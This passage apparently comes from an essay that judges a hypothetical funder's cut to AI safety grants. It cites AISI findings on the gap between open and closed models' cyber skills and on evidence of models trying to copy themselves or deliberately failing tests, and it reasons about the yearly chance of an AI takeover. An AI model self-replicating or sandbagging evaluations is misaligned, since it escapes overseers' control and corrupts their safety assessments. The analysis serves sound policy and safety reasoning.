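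The software repairs would have been worthwhile. AISI found that two recent models that anyone can download had cyber skills similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays at four to seven months, attackers will be able to download a model with skills similar to those of a closed model released in July 2026 sometime between November 2026 and February 2027. Hospitals and town halls that repaired their systems in the spring would be better prepared, regardless of how well models can plan.

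The funder's reasoning was worse than its results. It treated a finding about one month as a forecast, although the length of tasks that agents could finish was growing quickly. It also chose the wrong capability, working unsupervised for a week. A memo about predicting how an army will respond would have stayed accurate longer that summer.

The verdict also depends on the date chosen. If the funder had made the same cut in February 2025, it would have looked harmless that autumn, when AISI still had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves or fail tests without being told to. AISI's investment in alignment in February 2026 looks wise compared with the hypothetical cut, but by that autumn its first grantees had worked for only about eight months, too short a time to judge their research.

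The absence of a takeover is even weaker evidence that the cut was right. If the cut had doubled the yearly chance of a takeover from 1 percent to 2 percent, the year would still have passed without one 98 times in 100. The funder can learn more by checking whether its stated reason for the cut still holds, whether the software was repaired, and whether the people it stopped paying are still available.
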